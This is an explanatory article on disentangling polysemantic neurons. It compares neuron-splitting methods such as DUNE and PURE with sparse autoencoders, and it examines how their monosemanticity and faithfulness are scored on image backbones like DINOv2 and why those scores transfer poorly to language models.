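# Measuring how well polysemantic neurons are disentangled in language models, compared with vision backbones

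## Neurons that respond to several concepts, and methods that split them

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of a neural network, in either an image model or a language model, that responds to several unrelated concepts. Such neurons make mechanistic interpretability harder. This field tries to explain a network's behaviour through the parts that compute it, but observers can infer little from a neuron's activity if it could mean several different things. Researchers have therefore built methods that replace polysemantic neurons with units that each respond to one concept. Measuring whether such a method has worked is harder for text than for images.

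Each neuron in a neural network multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. This total is the neuron's pre-activation. Most neurons then apply a non-linear function, such as ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. In a convolutional image network, the comparable part is a channel, which applies the same weights at every location of the image and so has one activation per location. Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models and many image models, work on tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, or a small square patch in an image. A transformer neuron has one activation per token.

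A language model is a network that predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A vision backbone is a pretrained image encoder whose representations other systems use for tasks such as classifying or captioning pictures. The most important backbone here is DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels. Both kinds of model are far easier to inspect than a brain because, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. But the recordings are hard to interpret.

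### Polysemanticity and superposition

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give an example from a vision model and one from a language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. In Inception v1, an older image classifier, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron that responded to only one of these would be monosemantic.

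The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several concepts is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. These directions overlap, but the overlaps rarely cause confusion if each concept is absent from most inputs.

Superposition implies polysemanticity, because when a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, one as the direction (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Each neuron's activation changes with both concepts, even though there are only as many concepts as neurons, and rotating the axes would separate the concepts perfectly.

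Bricken and colleagues show that training can favour a polysemantic neuron even when nothing is in superposition. In their example, a model with one on-off neuron reads text in which exactly one of four equally common features is present at a time, and that feature determines the next token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training that minimises this loss will therefore favour the neuron that fires on both. They also found polysemantic neurons in practice, in models trained with activations so sparse that superposition could not occur.

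Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation for it. The distinction matters because a good decomposition needs more units than there were neurons if the concepts are in superposition, but not if they are only rotated. The ratio of units after decomposition to units before is called the expansion factor, and papers in this field report it with almost every result.

### Splitting the neurons a model already has

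One family of methods starts from a particular neuron and identifies the concepts it mixes. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 images that most strongly activated a neuron near the end of Inception V3, an image classifier. For each image, they recorded the activations of all 2,048 channels in the layer, averaged over the image, and then grouped images with similar activation vectors. They dropped outliers and groups of fewer than five images, then averaged the vectors in each remaining group and scaled the result to length one to get a concept vector. Neuron 35 yielded one vector for apples and one for sports scenes. Three images with a net-like pattern formed a group too small to keep.

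Their neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes. At one distance threshold, the procedure separates scuba divers from general underwater views such as coral, and at a higher threshold it merges them. Whether the neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends on how finely the investigator chooses to divide its responses. No later method has removed this ambiguity, which also affects any score of how well a neuron has been split.

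Grouping images by a layer's activations has another weakness, which *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) aims to fix. The activation vector describes everything in the picture, including things irrelevant to the neuron. In one of the paper's examples, two pictures activate a neuron for vegetation on the horizon for the same reason, but they can be far apart in activation space because one contains an aeroplane and the other a boat. *PURE* therefore clusters images by how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the neuron's activation. For each of the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly, it estimates these contributions by multiplying each unit's activation by the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to that unit. It then applies k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, usually with two clusters. For one neuron in a ResNet (a family of convolutional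 image classifiers), this separated images of shaggy dogs from images of mazes.

PURE splits a neuron into "virtual" neurons without changing the network. If a neuron responds to both dogs and mazes, PURE assigns a new image to one of the two concepts according to the nearest cluster centre. This labels the activation but doesn't give the investigator a separate dog unit to switch off.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) use class labels to split polysemantic channels into separate units. They look for channels that matter to two image classes and compute, for each class, the average contribution of every channel in the layer below. If the two profiles have a cosine similarity under 0.5, they treat the channel as polysemantic. Channel 1660 of a ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, had a similarity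 of 0.47. To split the channel, they make two copies of its incoming weights and delete the cauliflower connections from one and the clock connections from the other. Connections that belong to neither concept now appear twice, so a third, residual channel holds only those connections and is subtracted from the sum of the two copies to reproduce the original channel.

This method needs labels, so it can only be used for concepts that are classes in a labelled data set, and ordinary text has no such classes.

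### DUNE, step by step

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), a successor by an overlapping team, keeps the explicit split but drops both the labels and the residual. The name stands for "disentangling units with no error". In the paper's running example, a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, and the method replaces it with three subunits, the paper's term for the parts of a split neuron.

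The investigator runs a probing set, an unlabelled collection of images or text, through the model and keeps the k instances on which the neuron is most active. An instance is a single token or image location, so one image can supply several. For their main DINOv2 experiment, Bağcı and colleagues sampled two tokens from each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images and set k to 400,000, about one token in six. For their language models, they set k to 100,000 out of some two billion tokens, or one in twenty thousand. The text subunits are therefore based on a much smaller fraction of each neuron's activations.

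The method clusters a unit's contribution vectors. A contribution vector W⊙q is the entrywise product of the unit's incoming weights W and the previous layer's activations q. Its entries and the bias sum to the pre-activation, so it shows exactly how much each unit in the previous layer contributed, without a gradient estimate. The method scales every contribution vector to length one, to compare the pattern of sources regardless of strength, and groups the vectors with HDBSCAN. This algorithm finds dense clumps of points, leaves out ambiguous points, and infers the number of clusters from the data. Each cluster's representative r is the average of its members, weighted by how confidently they belong to it and rescaled to length one. If there is only one cluster, the method does not split the unit.

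**Share out the weights.** The method goes through the incoming weights one at a time and asks whether some group S of clusters clearly dominates the rest at that position. With a margin ρ between 0 and 1, the group wins position j if

ρ · (smallest |r_j| inside S) > (largest |r_j| outside S).

The method divides the whole weight equally among the subunits in the smallest group that passes and gives the other subunits zero. If no group passes, it divides the weight equally among all subunits. A group needs a very large lead to pass when ρ is low, but only a slight one when ρ is near 1. The method tries twenty values of ρ for each neuron and keeps the one at which the subunits respond most to their own cluster and least to the others. Each subunit's share of the bias is its average share of the weights.

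The subunits' shares of each weight and of the bias add up to the original values, so their activations add up to the neuron's original pre-activation on every input. Summing the subunits therefore gives the rest of the network the same values as before.

For example, suppose a unit has incoming weights (2, 3, 1), the clustering returns two representatives, (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), and ρ is 0.5.

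| Position | Original weight | Representatives | Test | Subunit A | Subunit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 > 0.1, A wins | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 > 0.1, B wins | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 < 0.4, nobody wins | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The subunits have weights (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 3, 0.5), which add up to (2, 3, 1). With zero bias and the input q = (1, 0, 1), which is typical of the first concept, the original unit gives 3 and the subunits give 2.5 and 0.5. On q = (0, 1, 1), the original gives 4 and the subunits give 0.5 and 3.5. Each subunit is strong on its own concept and faintly active on the other's, because they share the third weight. (The channel splitting of Hesse and colleagues would have produced (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), with (0, 0, 1) to subtract.) Such faint activity is typical of DUNE's subunits, which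 are seldom exactly zero and sometimes negative. A scoring rule that counts any non-zero response as "active" will therefore treat them differently from units that are usually zero.

Like PURE and the work of Hesse and colleagues, the method assumes that different concepts reach a neuron by different routes. If two concepts arrive through the same upstream units in the same proportions, their contribution vectors coincide and clustering cannot separate them. The exact version also requires a layer whose pre-activation is a plain weighted sum. Bağcı and colleagues apply it to linear layers and the equivalent convolutions, and leave attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer, for later work.

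The method is not specific to images, and the same team ran it unchanged on two small language models. Neuron 139 in layer 16 of Google's Gemma 3 270M responds to both web-page styling code and conversational prose. DUNE split it into 24 subunits. Of the eight that the evaluation sampled, one responds to the opening lines of scripts, one to font specifications, one to the Middle East, and one to discussions of whiteness as a social concept. These are more coherent than the original neuron, but the sample covers a third of the subunits and shows a few passages for each. Judging whether they are typical requires a score over many units.

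### Learning a new dictionary

The other family of methods does not ask what any given neuron is mixing. It takes the activation vector of a whole layer and learns a fresh set of directions in which to express it. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network with an encoder and a decoder. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation vector x passes through

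f = ReLU(E(x − d) + e)  (encoder)

x̂ = Df + d  (decoder)

where E and D are weight matrices, and d and e are biases. The entries of f are the latents. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of directions, each scaled by how active its latent is. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the latents).

The squared error pushes the reconstruction towards the original. The penalty, weighted by λ, pushes most latents to zero on any given input. Some later variants replace the penalty with a hard limit. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the K largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

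Sparsity makes the task solvable. An SAE usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons, so infinitely many combinations of latents would reproduce the same x. Requiring that only a few be active narrows the choice, and if the superposition hypothesis is right, the sparse answer should be close to the concepts the model represents. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents (expansion factors of 1 to 256) on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

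An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations through a wide set of latents, most of which are inactive on any given input. A transcoder uses the same kind of latents but is trained to predict the layer's output from its input, so it approximates the layer's computation.

Each DUNE subunit has a parent neuron, so an investigator can compare the two directly. An SAE latent has no parent neuron, and its direction may involve hundreds of neurons, so a claim that an SAE has "disentangled" a layer rests on comparing the population of latents with the population of neurons. However, splitting each neuron separately can produce duplicates. If several neurons respond to dogs, each will produce its own dog subunit.

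The table sets out the methods by properties that bear on evaluation, following the classification that Bağcı and colleagues give.

| Method | What it groups or learns | Needs class labels | Gives units one can edit | Keeps the model's output exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors (O'Mahony and colleagues) | Activations of the neuron's own layer | No | No | Yes, the model stays untouched |
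| PURE (Dreyer and colleagues) | Contributions from the layer below | No | No | Yes, the model stays untouched |
| Channel splitting (Hesse and colleagues) | Average contributions per class | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DUNE (Bağcı and colleagues) | Contribution vectors W⊙q | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary for a layer's activations | No | Yes | No |
| Transcoder | A sparse imitation of a layer's computation | No | Yes | No |

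### Two quantities to measure

Evaluating any of these methods requires knowing both its monosemanticity and its faithfulness. Monosemanticity is how close each new unit comes to responding to a single concept. Faithfulness is how closely the model's behavior matches its original behavior when the decomposition replaces the original layer.

Faithfulness and monosemanticity are each easy to achieve alone. Leaving the layer unchanged preserves faithfulness perfectly, but the neurons remain mixed. Keeping only a handful of directions with obvious meanings makes every remaining unit look clean, but the model no longer works. An SAE sits between these extremes, and λ helps determine where. Raising λ reduces the number of latents active at once, which tends to make each one easier to describe. But the reconstruction omits whatever the active latents cannot express, which may be the faint or tangled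 material that nobody could have labelled. An SAE can therefore become more monosemantic by failing to represent what is hard to interpret.

DUNE removes one side of this trade-off because its pieces sum exactly to the original unit, whatever the clusters look like. Bağcı and colleagues report that it also matches or beats most SAEs on monosemanticity on DINOv2, but that its results on text are more mixed. An exact sum is not evidence that a split is meaningful, since randomly splitting the weights (2, 3, 1) into two vectors that add up to them would reproduce the original unit just as well. Evaluations of splitting methods therefore rely almost entirely on monosemanticity scores, which depend on what the evaluator counts as one concept.

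## How split neurons are scored in image models

Early evaluations of neurons in image models took their concepts from a fixed list. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) uses images in which objects, parts and materials are outlined and named. Researchers record where a unit is active in each image and measure how much that area overlaps with the outlines for each concept. A unit whose active areas match the outlines of dogs counts as a dog detector. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) object that this procedure looks for one label per unit, so it is not suited to finding units that match two.

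The list of labelled concepts also has to contain every concept the network might have learned. Some evaluations, such as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), still use such labels, but the methods for splitting neurons mostly rely on scores that don't need them. Bağcı and colleagues used several of these scores to evaluate DUNE. They measured how similar a unit's top images are and how well one named concept predicts its activations, and they had vision-language models compare units visually. They also checked faithfulness using classification accuracy and reconstruction.

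### Choosing the images

Bağcı and colleagues built every decomposition from ImageNet's training images and scored it on the 50,000 images in the validation set. An image contains many tokens, so they defined a unit's activation on an image as its highest activation on any token. Sorting the images by this value gives the unit's top-activating images. The scores use from 9 of these images, for the vision-language judges, to 100, for the main similarity score.

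A picture of a dog on a beach may activate a neuron because of the dog or because of the sand. In PURE, Dreyer and colleagues address this by cropping each picture to the part that activates the neuron. Bağcı and colleagues instead take the model's representation of the single token where the neuron activates most strongly. Their judges receive whole pictures and must work out what the pictures share.

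Top images cover only the upper end of a unit's activation range. A neuron that responds strongly to dogs and moderately to violins may have no violins among its top 100 images, and will look monosemantic. Using a fixed number of images also works less well for units that respond to narrow categories. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a unit that responds to only one breed of dog can have at most 50 correct images in its top 100.

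### Similarity among the top images

The coherence score, or C-Score, is the average similarity between a unit's 100 top images. Let eᵢ be the representation of image i at the token where the unit peaks, scaled to length one, and let wᵢ be the unit's activation there, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then

C = (‖Σ wᵢeᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢ²) / ((Σ wᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ²).

The squared length of the weighted sum includes the cosine similarity of every pair of images, multiplied by both images' weights. It also includes each image paired with itself, and the subtraction removes these terms. Dividing by the total weight of the remaining pairs gives the weighted average similarity, which Bağcı and colleagues report as a percentage.

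Suppose a neuron has four top images, two identical pictures of dogs and two identical pictures of violins, all with weight 1. Each dog picture has the representation (1, 0) and each violin picture (0, 1). The four representations sum to (2, 2), whose squared length is 8, so the score is (8 − 4) / (16 − 4) = 1/3. Of the six pairs of images, two match perfectly and four have nothing in common. After a clean split, the dog subunit has two top images, whose representations sum to (2, 0), so its score is (4 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1. The violin subunit also scores 1.

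With 100 images instead of four, a neuron that divides evenly between two unrelated concepts scores 49/99, or about 0.49. A neuron with one loosely defined concept can get the same score, so a middling C-Score is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of neuron. Unequal weights make the score even harder to interpret. If the violins in the four-image example have weight 0.2, the mixed neuron's score rises from 0.33 to 0.57, although the neuron still responds to both concepts.

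### Other scores based on similarity

The C-Score is a modified form of the MonoSemanticity Score, which Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Their score is also an average of pairwise similarities weighted by activation, but it covers all the images in the probing set instead of the top 100. It also takes the similarities from a separate image encoder. To score units from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, they used DINOv2. (Their printed formula divides by the number of image pairs, but the scores of 1.00 that they report imply division by the total weight, as in the C-Score.)

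Any such score depends on closeness in an embedding space matching what people would call the same concept. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledged this assumption when they scored PURE by CLIP distances within and between its clusters. Pach and colleagues tested it by showing 71 people pairs of image grids, each grid holding the 16 top images of one unit, and asking which grid looked more focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority answer agreed with the MonoSemanticity Score 79% of the time. Agreement rose above 90% for the largest differences in score but was only 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, so the score is a poor guide to small differences.

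Using all the images is a problem for ordinary neurons, which are at least slightly active on almost every image. The original CLIP neurons in one layer scored an average of 0.0135 (standard deviation 0.0003) with DINOv2 as the encoder, and 0.48 with CLIP as the encoder. Each average is probably little more than the average similarity of two random ImageNet images under that encoder. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured this background similarity directly and found 0.52 for a CLIP encoder and 0.07 for DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. Scores from different encoders are not comparable without adjusting for this background. Part of an SAE's advantage over the original neurons on this score also comes from its latents being zero on most images.

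Results also depend on which units are reported. Matryoshka SAEs have nested dictionaries, so the first few latents must already give a rough reconstruction. On CLIP's last layer, their best latent's score rose from 0.82 at expansion factor 1 to 1.00 at factor 64, while the average latent's score rose from 0.16 to 0.23 at factor 4 and then fell to 0.13. A latent that is active on just two near-identical images scores close to 1, and a very wide dictionary is more likely to contain such a latent.

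Researchers disagree about whether the encoder should be separate. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) computes the MonoSemanticity Score on the patch embeddings that the SAE learned to reconstruct, on the grounds that image-level embeddings come from a distribution the SAE was not trained on. Bağcı and colleagues also use the backbone's own representation, so that the score reflects only distinctions the backbone makes. Filus and Pokuciński don't use embeddings. They list the latents active on each image and score a latent by how much these lists overlap among the images that activate it. On DINOv3, their scores mostly agree with the MonoSemanticity Score. But the method compares images using the SAE's own latents, so flaws in the SAE can distort its score.

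*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) defines Clarity and Polysemanticity. Clarity is the unweighted average of the pairwise similarities. To compute Polysemanticity, the evaluator divides the top images into two clusters, sums the embeddings in each, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. The mixed dog-and-violin neuron has a Clarity of 1/3 and a Polysemanticity of 1, while each clean half has a Clarity of 1 and a Polysemanticity of 0. Bağcı and colleagues computed both scores from 30 top images with CLIP as the encoder, so the scores are a useful check on a C-Score computed inside DINOv2.

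Gupta and Kumar's polysemanticity index measures how cleanly a neuron's responses fall into separate groups, with high values indicating polysemanticity. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a channel, embed them with CLIP and cluster them. They then measure three properties of the clusters: how well separated they are, how closely they match ImageNet-style class labels, and how clearly each one fits a single text description. They estimate the chance level for each measure and rescale the result so that 0.5 represents chance. The index is the product of the three rescaled values, so it is high only when all three are high. A low value can mean that the neuron responds to one concept, or to several that are too blurred to separate.

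Comparing each neuron with chance improves on the other scores, but one of the three comparisons looks faulty. To simulate embeddings without cluster structure, Gupta and Kumar apply the same random rotation to all of them. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters should be exactly as well separated as before. The procedure they describe would not easily produce the near-perfect separation from chance that they report for this comparison. The ranking of neurons is also unstable, because rankings based on 30 or 40 patches correlate at only about 0.4 with those based on 50.

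### Predicting activations from a named concept

A unit's top images may all show dogs even though it stays inactive for many other dogs. SIM@1 therefore tests how well a concept predicts the unit's activation. It comes from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), which describes a neuron as a weighted combination of named concepts. One neuron in the paper responds to military ships and aircraft and also to bald eagles, so explaining it takes more than one concept. The "@1" means that the explanation may use only one concept.

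Bağcı and colleagues compute SIM@1 in two stages. First, they use SigLIP2, an image-and-text model, to estimate how strongly each concept is present in each training and validation image, and they choose the concept that best fits the unit. Then they use a larger SigLIP2 model to estimate the chosen concept's presence in images not used in the first stage, and they convert this estimate into a predicted activation with a fitted weight. SIM@1 is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over units and multiplied by 100.

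For example, suppose a unit is equally active on dogs and violins, each of which appears in a tenth of the images, and inactive on everything else. A perfect dog detector correlates with this unit at only 0.67, because the detector is inactive on violins. After a clean split, the detector correlates with the dog subunit at 1.

SIM@1 uses the whole probing range, so weak responses count, and it does not use the backbone's own embedding space. However, it depends on the list of candidate concepts and on what SigLIP2 can recognise. A unit that detects a texture that has no name will score badly, even if it responds consistently.

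### Vision-language models as judges

Bağcı and colleagues also used three vision-language models in place of human raters: Qwen3-VL-30B, Gemma-3-27B and InternVL3-14B. Each model compares two grids, each showing the nine top images of one unit, and picks the more coherent one. The instructions define coherence as a shared object, part, colour, texture, material or shape. The majority decides, and every pair appears a second time with the positions swapped because models sometimes favour one side. With 50 units per method, 12 methods and three samplings of the training tokens, each model made 19,800 comparisons.

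In one published comparison, all three judge models chose a grid of small dogs over a grid of mixed images, but they described the mixed grid differently. InternVL3 listed a roof where Qwen3-VL listed solar thermal tubes and Gemma listed bamboo. The judges can evidently pick the right grid without identifying every image correctly, but they may be less reliable when the difference between two grids is smaller.

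A method's rank also depends on which other methods are tested. Ranking second of twelve is different from ranking second of six, and neither rank measures how coherent the units are in absolute terms. The share of comparisons that a method wins is more informative.

### Accuracy and reconstruction

To measure faithfulness, Bağcı and colleagues put each method's reconstruction in place of the original representation and let the rest of the model classify ImageNet images. They also compute

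R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²,

where a is an original activation, â its reconstruction and ā the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 100%. Predicting the mean every time gives 0%, and anything worse gives a negative number.

Accuracy is a more forgiving measure than explained variance. On a vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels, one method reproduced only 67% of the variance, yet accuracy fell by just 0.2 points. The missing variance evidently had little to do with ImageNet's categories, but it might matter for another task. A fuller test of whether a decomposition preserves behaviour therefore needs more than one classification score.

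### The comparison on DINOv2

The main experiment uses the 768-unit last layer of DINOv2-B/14, a medium-sized version of the backbone. At expansion factor 8, the methods replace these units with about 6,100 new ones. PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variance, cannot produce more units than it starts with, so Bağcı and colleagues ran it at its best setting, a factor of 0.25. Semi-NMF, the other linear method, represents each activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, with no negative weights.

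| Method | C-Score | SIM@1 | Comparisons won (%) | Accuracy (%) | R² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 42.8 | 84.3 | 100 |
| PCA | 33.0 | 14.5 | 53.9 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
| Standard SAE | 19.3 | 10.8 | 35.3 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 47.4 | 82.2 | 88.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 27.3 | 84.3 | 100.0 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 50.6 | 30.0 | 52.7 | 82.1 | 89.2 |
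| Matryoshka SAE | 52.1 | 30.2 | 49.2 | 82.1 | 88.7 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Transcoder | 35.8 | 17.2 | 33.7 | 79.7 | 82.2 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 100 |

DUNE raised the C-Score from 36.2 to 64.9 and SIM@1 from 10.5 to 34.1 without losing accuracy. The five SAEs with C-Scores above 45 lost between 1.4 and 3.0 points of accuracy, and the standard SAE lost 6.7. DUNE leads clearly on the C-Score, but on SIM@1 it is only about one point ahead of the Archetypal SAE, a variant designed to learn similar directions on every run. DUNE's results varied by almost that much between samplings.

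A SIM@1 of 34 is also low in absolute terms. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.34, so the best single concept accounts for about 12% of the variation in a unit's activation. DUNE's subunits are much easier to describe than the original neurons, but no single concept explains most of what a typical subunit does.

The judges preferred Semi-NMF, which won 78% of its comparisons, while DUNE won 67%. But Semi-NMF reproduced only 57% of the variance, so its units may look coherent partly because of what it left out. DUNE had the highest Clarity score, 68.0, while Semi-NMF scored 55.9, below the original neurons' 59.9. On Polysemanticity, DUNE and the Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects its latents one after another, both scored about 15, against 23.5 for the original neurons.

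Clarity rises by 8 points, much less than the C-Score's gain of nearly 29. This is partly because CLIP's high background similarity leaves less room for improvement, and may also be because the C-Score uses DINOv2's own space.

The weakest SAE rows probably reflect tuning more than architecture. Bağcı and colleagues chose each SAE's settings by weighting reconstruction and sparsity equally, without regard to monosemanticity. For the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent a learned threshold, this selected a version that reconstructs almost perfectly but separates almost nothing. The standard SAE had a C-Score of 19.3 here but 54.6 on the label-trained transformer. Scores also depend on sparsity, so each SAE row shows the result at only one setting. All the TopK-style SAEs in the table had a target of 20 active latents per token. When Pach and colleagues reduced this number from 50 to 1 on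 CLIP, the average MonoSemanticity Score rose from 0.07 to 0.37, while R² fell from 75% to 31%.

### Controls and ablations

Having eight times as many units might improve the scores even if the split were meaningless. To test this, Bağcı and colleagues divided each neuron's incoming weights into random groups. In other variants, they clustered the layer's raw activations, used each cluster's centre as a direction, and took the dot product with that direction as the new unit's activation. Finally, they replaced DUNE's clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, with k-means.

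| How the units were made | C-Score | SIM@1 | Judges' rank among these five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of the weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
| Raw activations, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
| Raw activations, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |
| DUNE with k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| DUNE with HDBSCAN | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |

Random splitting did not change the C-Score and raised SIM@1 by only three points. DUNE's gains therefore depend on how it divides the weights.

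The raw-activation variants cast more doubt on the C-Score. They beat DUNE by about 15 points on the C-Score but did much worse on SIM@1, and the judges ranked the k-means version last, below random splitting. If a unit's activation is the dot product of an image's representation with a direction c, its top images are largely those whose representations point along c. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with c and the images otherwise differ at random, their similarity to one another is about 0.9², or 0.81. The C-Score measures similarity in that same space, so it is high whether or not c corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

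DUNE has less of this advantage because it clusters the layer's inputs, and its lead on Clarity does not depend on DINOv2's space. But the ablation means that a high C-Score is weak evidence for any method that builds its units from the same representation the evaluator uses to measure similarity.

The best configuration of DUNE also depends on which of the two main scores is used. In a separate set of runs at expansion factor 4, Bağcı and colleagues tried nine clustering configurations. The default had the highest C-Score, 62.7, but the lowest SIM@1, 28.6. Compressing the contribution vectors before clustering gave a C-Score of 54.2 and a SIM@1 of 39.2.

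A decomposition that finds different concepts on each run is hard to trust, so Bağcı and colleagues also matched the units from three runs and measured how similar their directions were. DUNE scored 91.7%, the Archetypal SAE 86.9% and the Matryoshka SAE 50.8%. The test was easier for DUNE because the SAEs started each run from a different random initialisation. DUNE has no random initialisation, so its runs differed only through small numerical variations in the clustering.

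### Other backbones and other sizes

Bağcı and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and expansion factors. Each cell below gives DUNE's score, then the best SAE's. They compared DUNE with the full set of methods on the label-trained transformer, and with the four strongest SAEs and the original neurons in the other settings.

| Setting | C-Score | SIM@1 | DUNE's rank with the judges |
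|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained ViT-B/16 | 71.1 / 59.2 | 42.9 / 45.1 | 1 of 12 |
| SigLIP2-B/16 | 68.0 / 55.7 | 24.0 / 22.8 | 2 of 6 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 65.9 / 61.4 | 30.2 / 37.2 | 3 of 6 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 32.7 / 30.4 | 18.5 / 33.0 | 4 of 6 |
| DINOv2-B/14, factor 4 | 62.7 / 62.0 | 28.6 / 40.4 | 4 of 6 |
| DINOv2-B/14, factor 16 | 66.8 / 55.4 | 36.2 / 30.2 | 1 of 6 |

DUNE has the highest C-Score in every row, but its results in the other columns are mixed. On DINOv2-L, the larger version of the backbone, all four SAEs beat it on SIM@1. DUNE does worst on ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network, where its SIM@1 of 18.5 is barely above the original neurons' 18.2, while the best SAE reached 33.0. None of the SAEs lost more than 0.1 points of accuracy on that model, so DUNE's exactness gave it almost no advantage in accuracy, although the SAEs' R² was between 74% and 85%.

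Changing the expansion factor alone can change which method scores higher. On DINOv2-B, the Archetypal SAE's SIM@1 falls from 40.4 at factor 4 to 33.0 at factor 8 and 26.1 at factor 16. DUNE's rises from 28.6 to 34.1 to 36.2 at the same factors, although at factor 16 its clustering produced only 11.4 times as many units instead of 16. The headline comparison uses factor 8, which is close to where the two methods' scores cross.

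## Why the image procedure does not carry over to text

When Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to language models, they kept the reconstruction R² and replaced the rest of the scoring. Each step of an image evaluation has a counterpart in text, but most of these counterparts are harder to carry out or interpret.

| Step | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a probing set | Usually ImageNet | One or more collections of text |
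| Show what activates the unit | A picture, or the part where the unit peaks | A token with its surrounding text |
| Measure similarity | Image encoder | Sentence encoder |
| Name the concept | Image classes, annotated objects | Free description |
| Check the model's behaviour | Classification accuracy | Next-token predictions |
| Inspect the examples | A grid of nine images | Passages that someone must read |

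### The probing text and the BERT illusion

Text has no default probing set comparable to ImageNet. Novels, encyclopaedia articles, forum questions and code differ in subject, vocabulary and layout, so a unit may look different depending on which of them is used to probe it.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google, 2021) describes a case of this in BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting it word by word. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT puts a marker at the start of every sentence, and the marker's vector in the last layer, which has 768 entries, serves as a summary of the sentence. The researchers treated each entry as a neuron and read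 the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

In the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In the novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. An investigator with only one of these corpora could have confidently given the neuron a clear label, but the label would have been different for each corpus.

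Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top-activating ones or random. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The annotators also read the top sentences for random directions, which mix all 768 entries in arbitrary proportions, and found patterns in 82% of those sets. A clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences therefore did not distinguish the neuron from a random direction.

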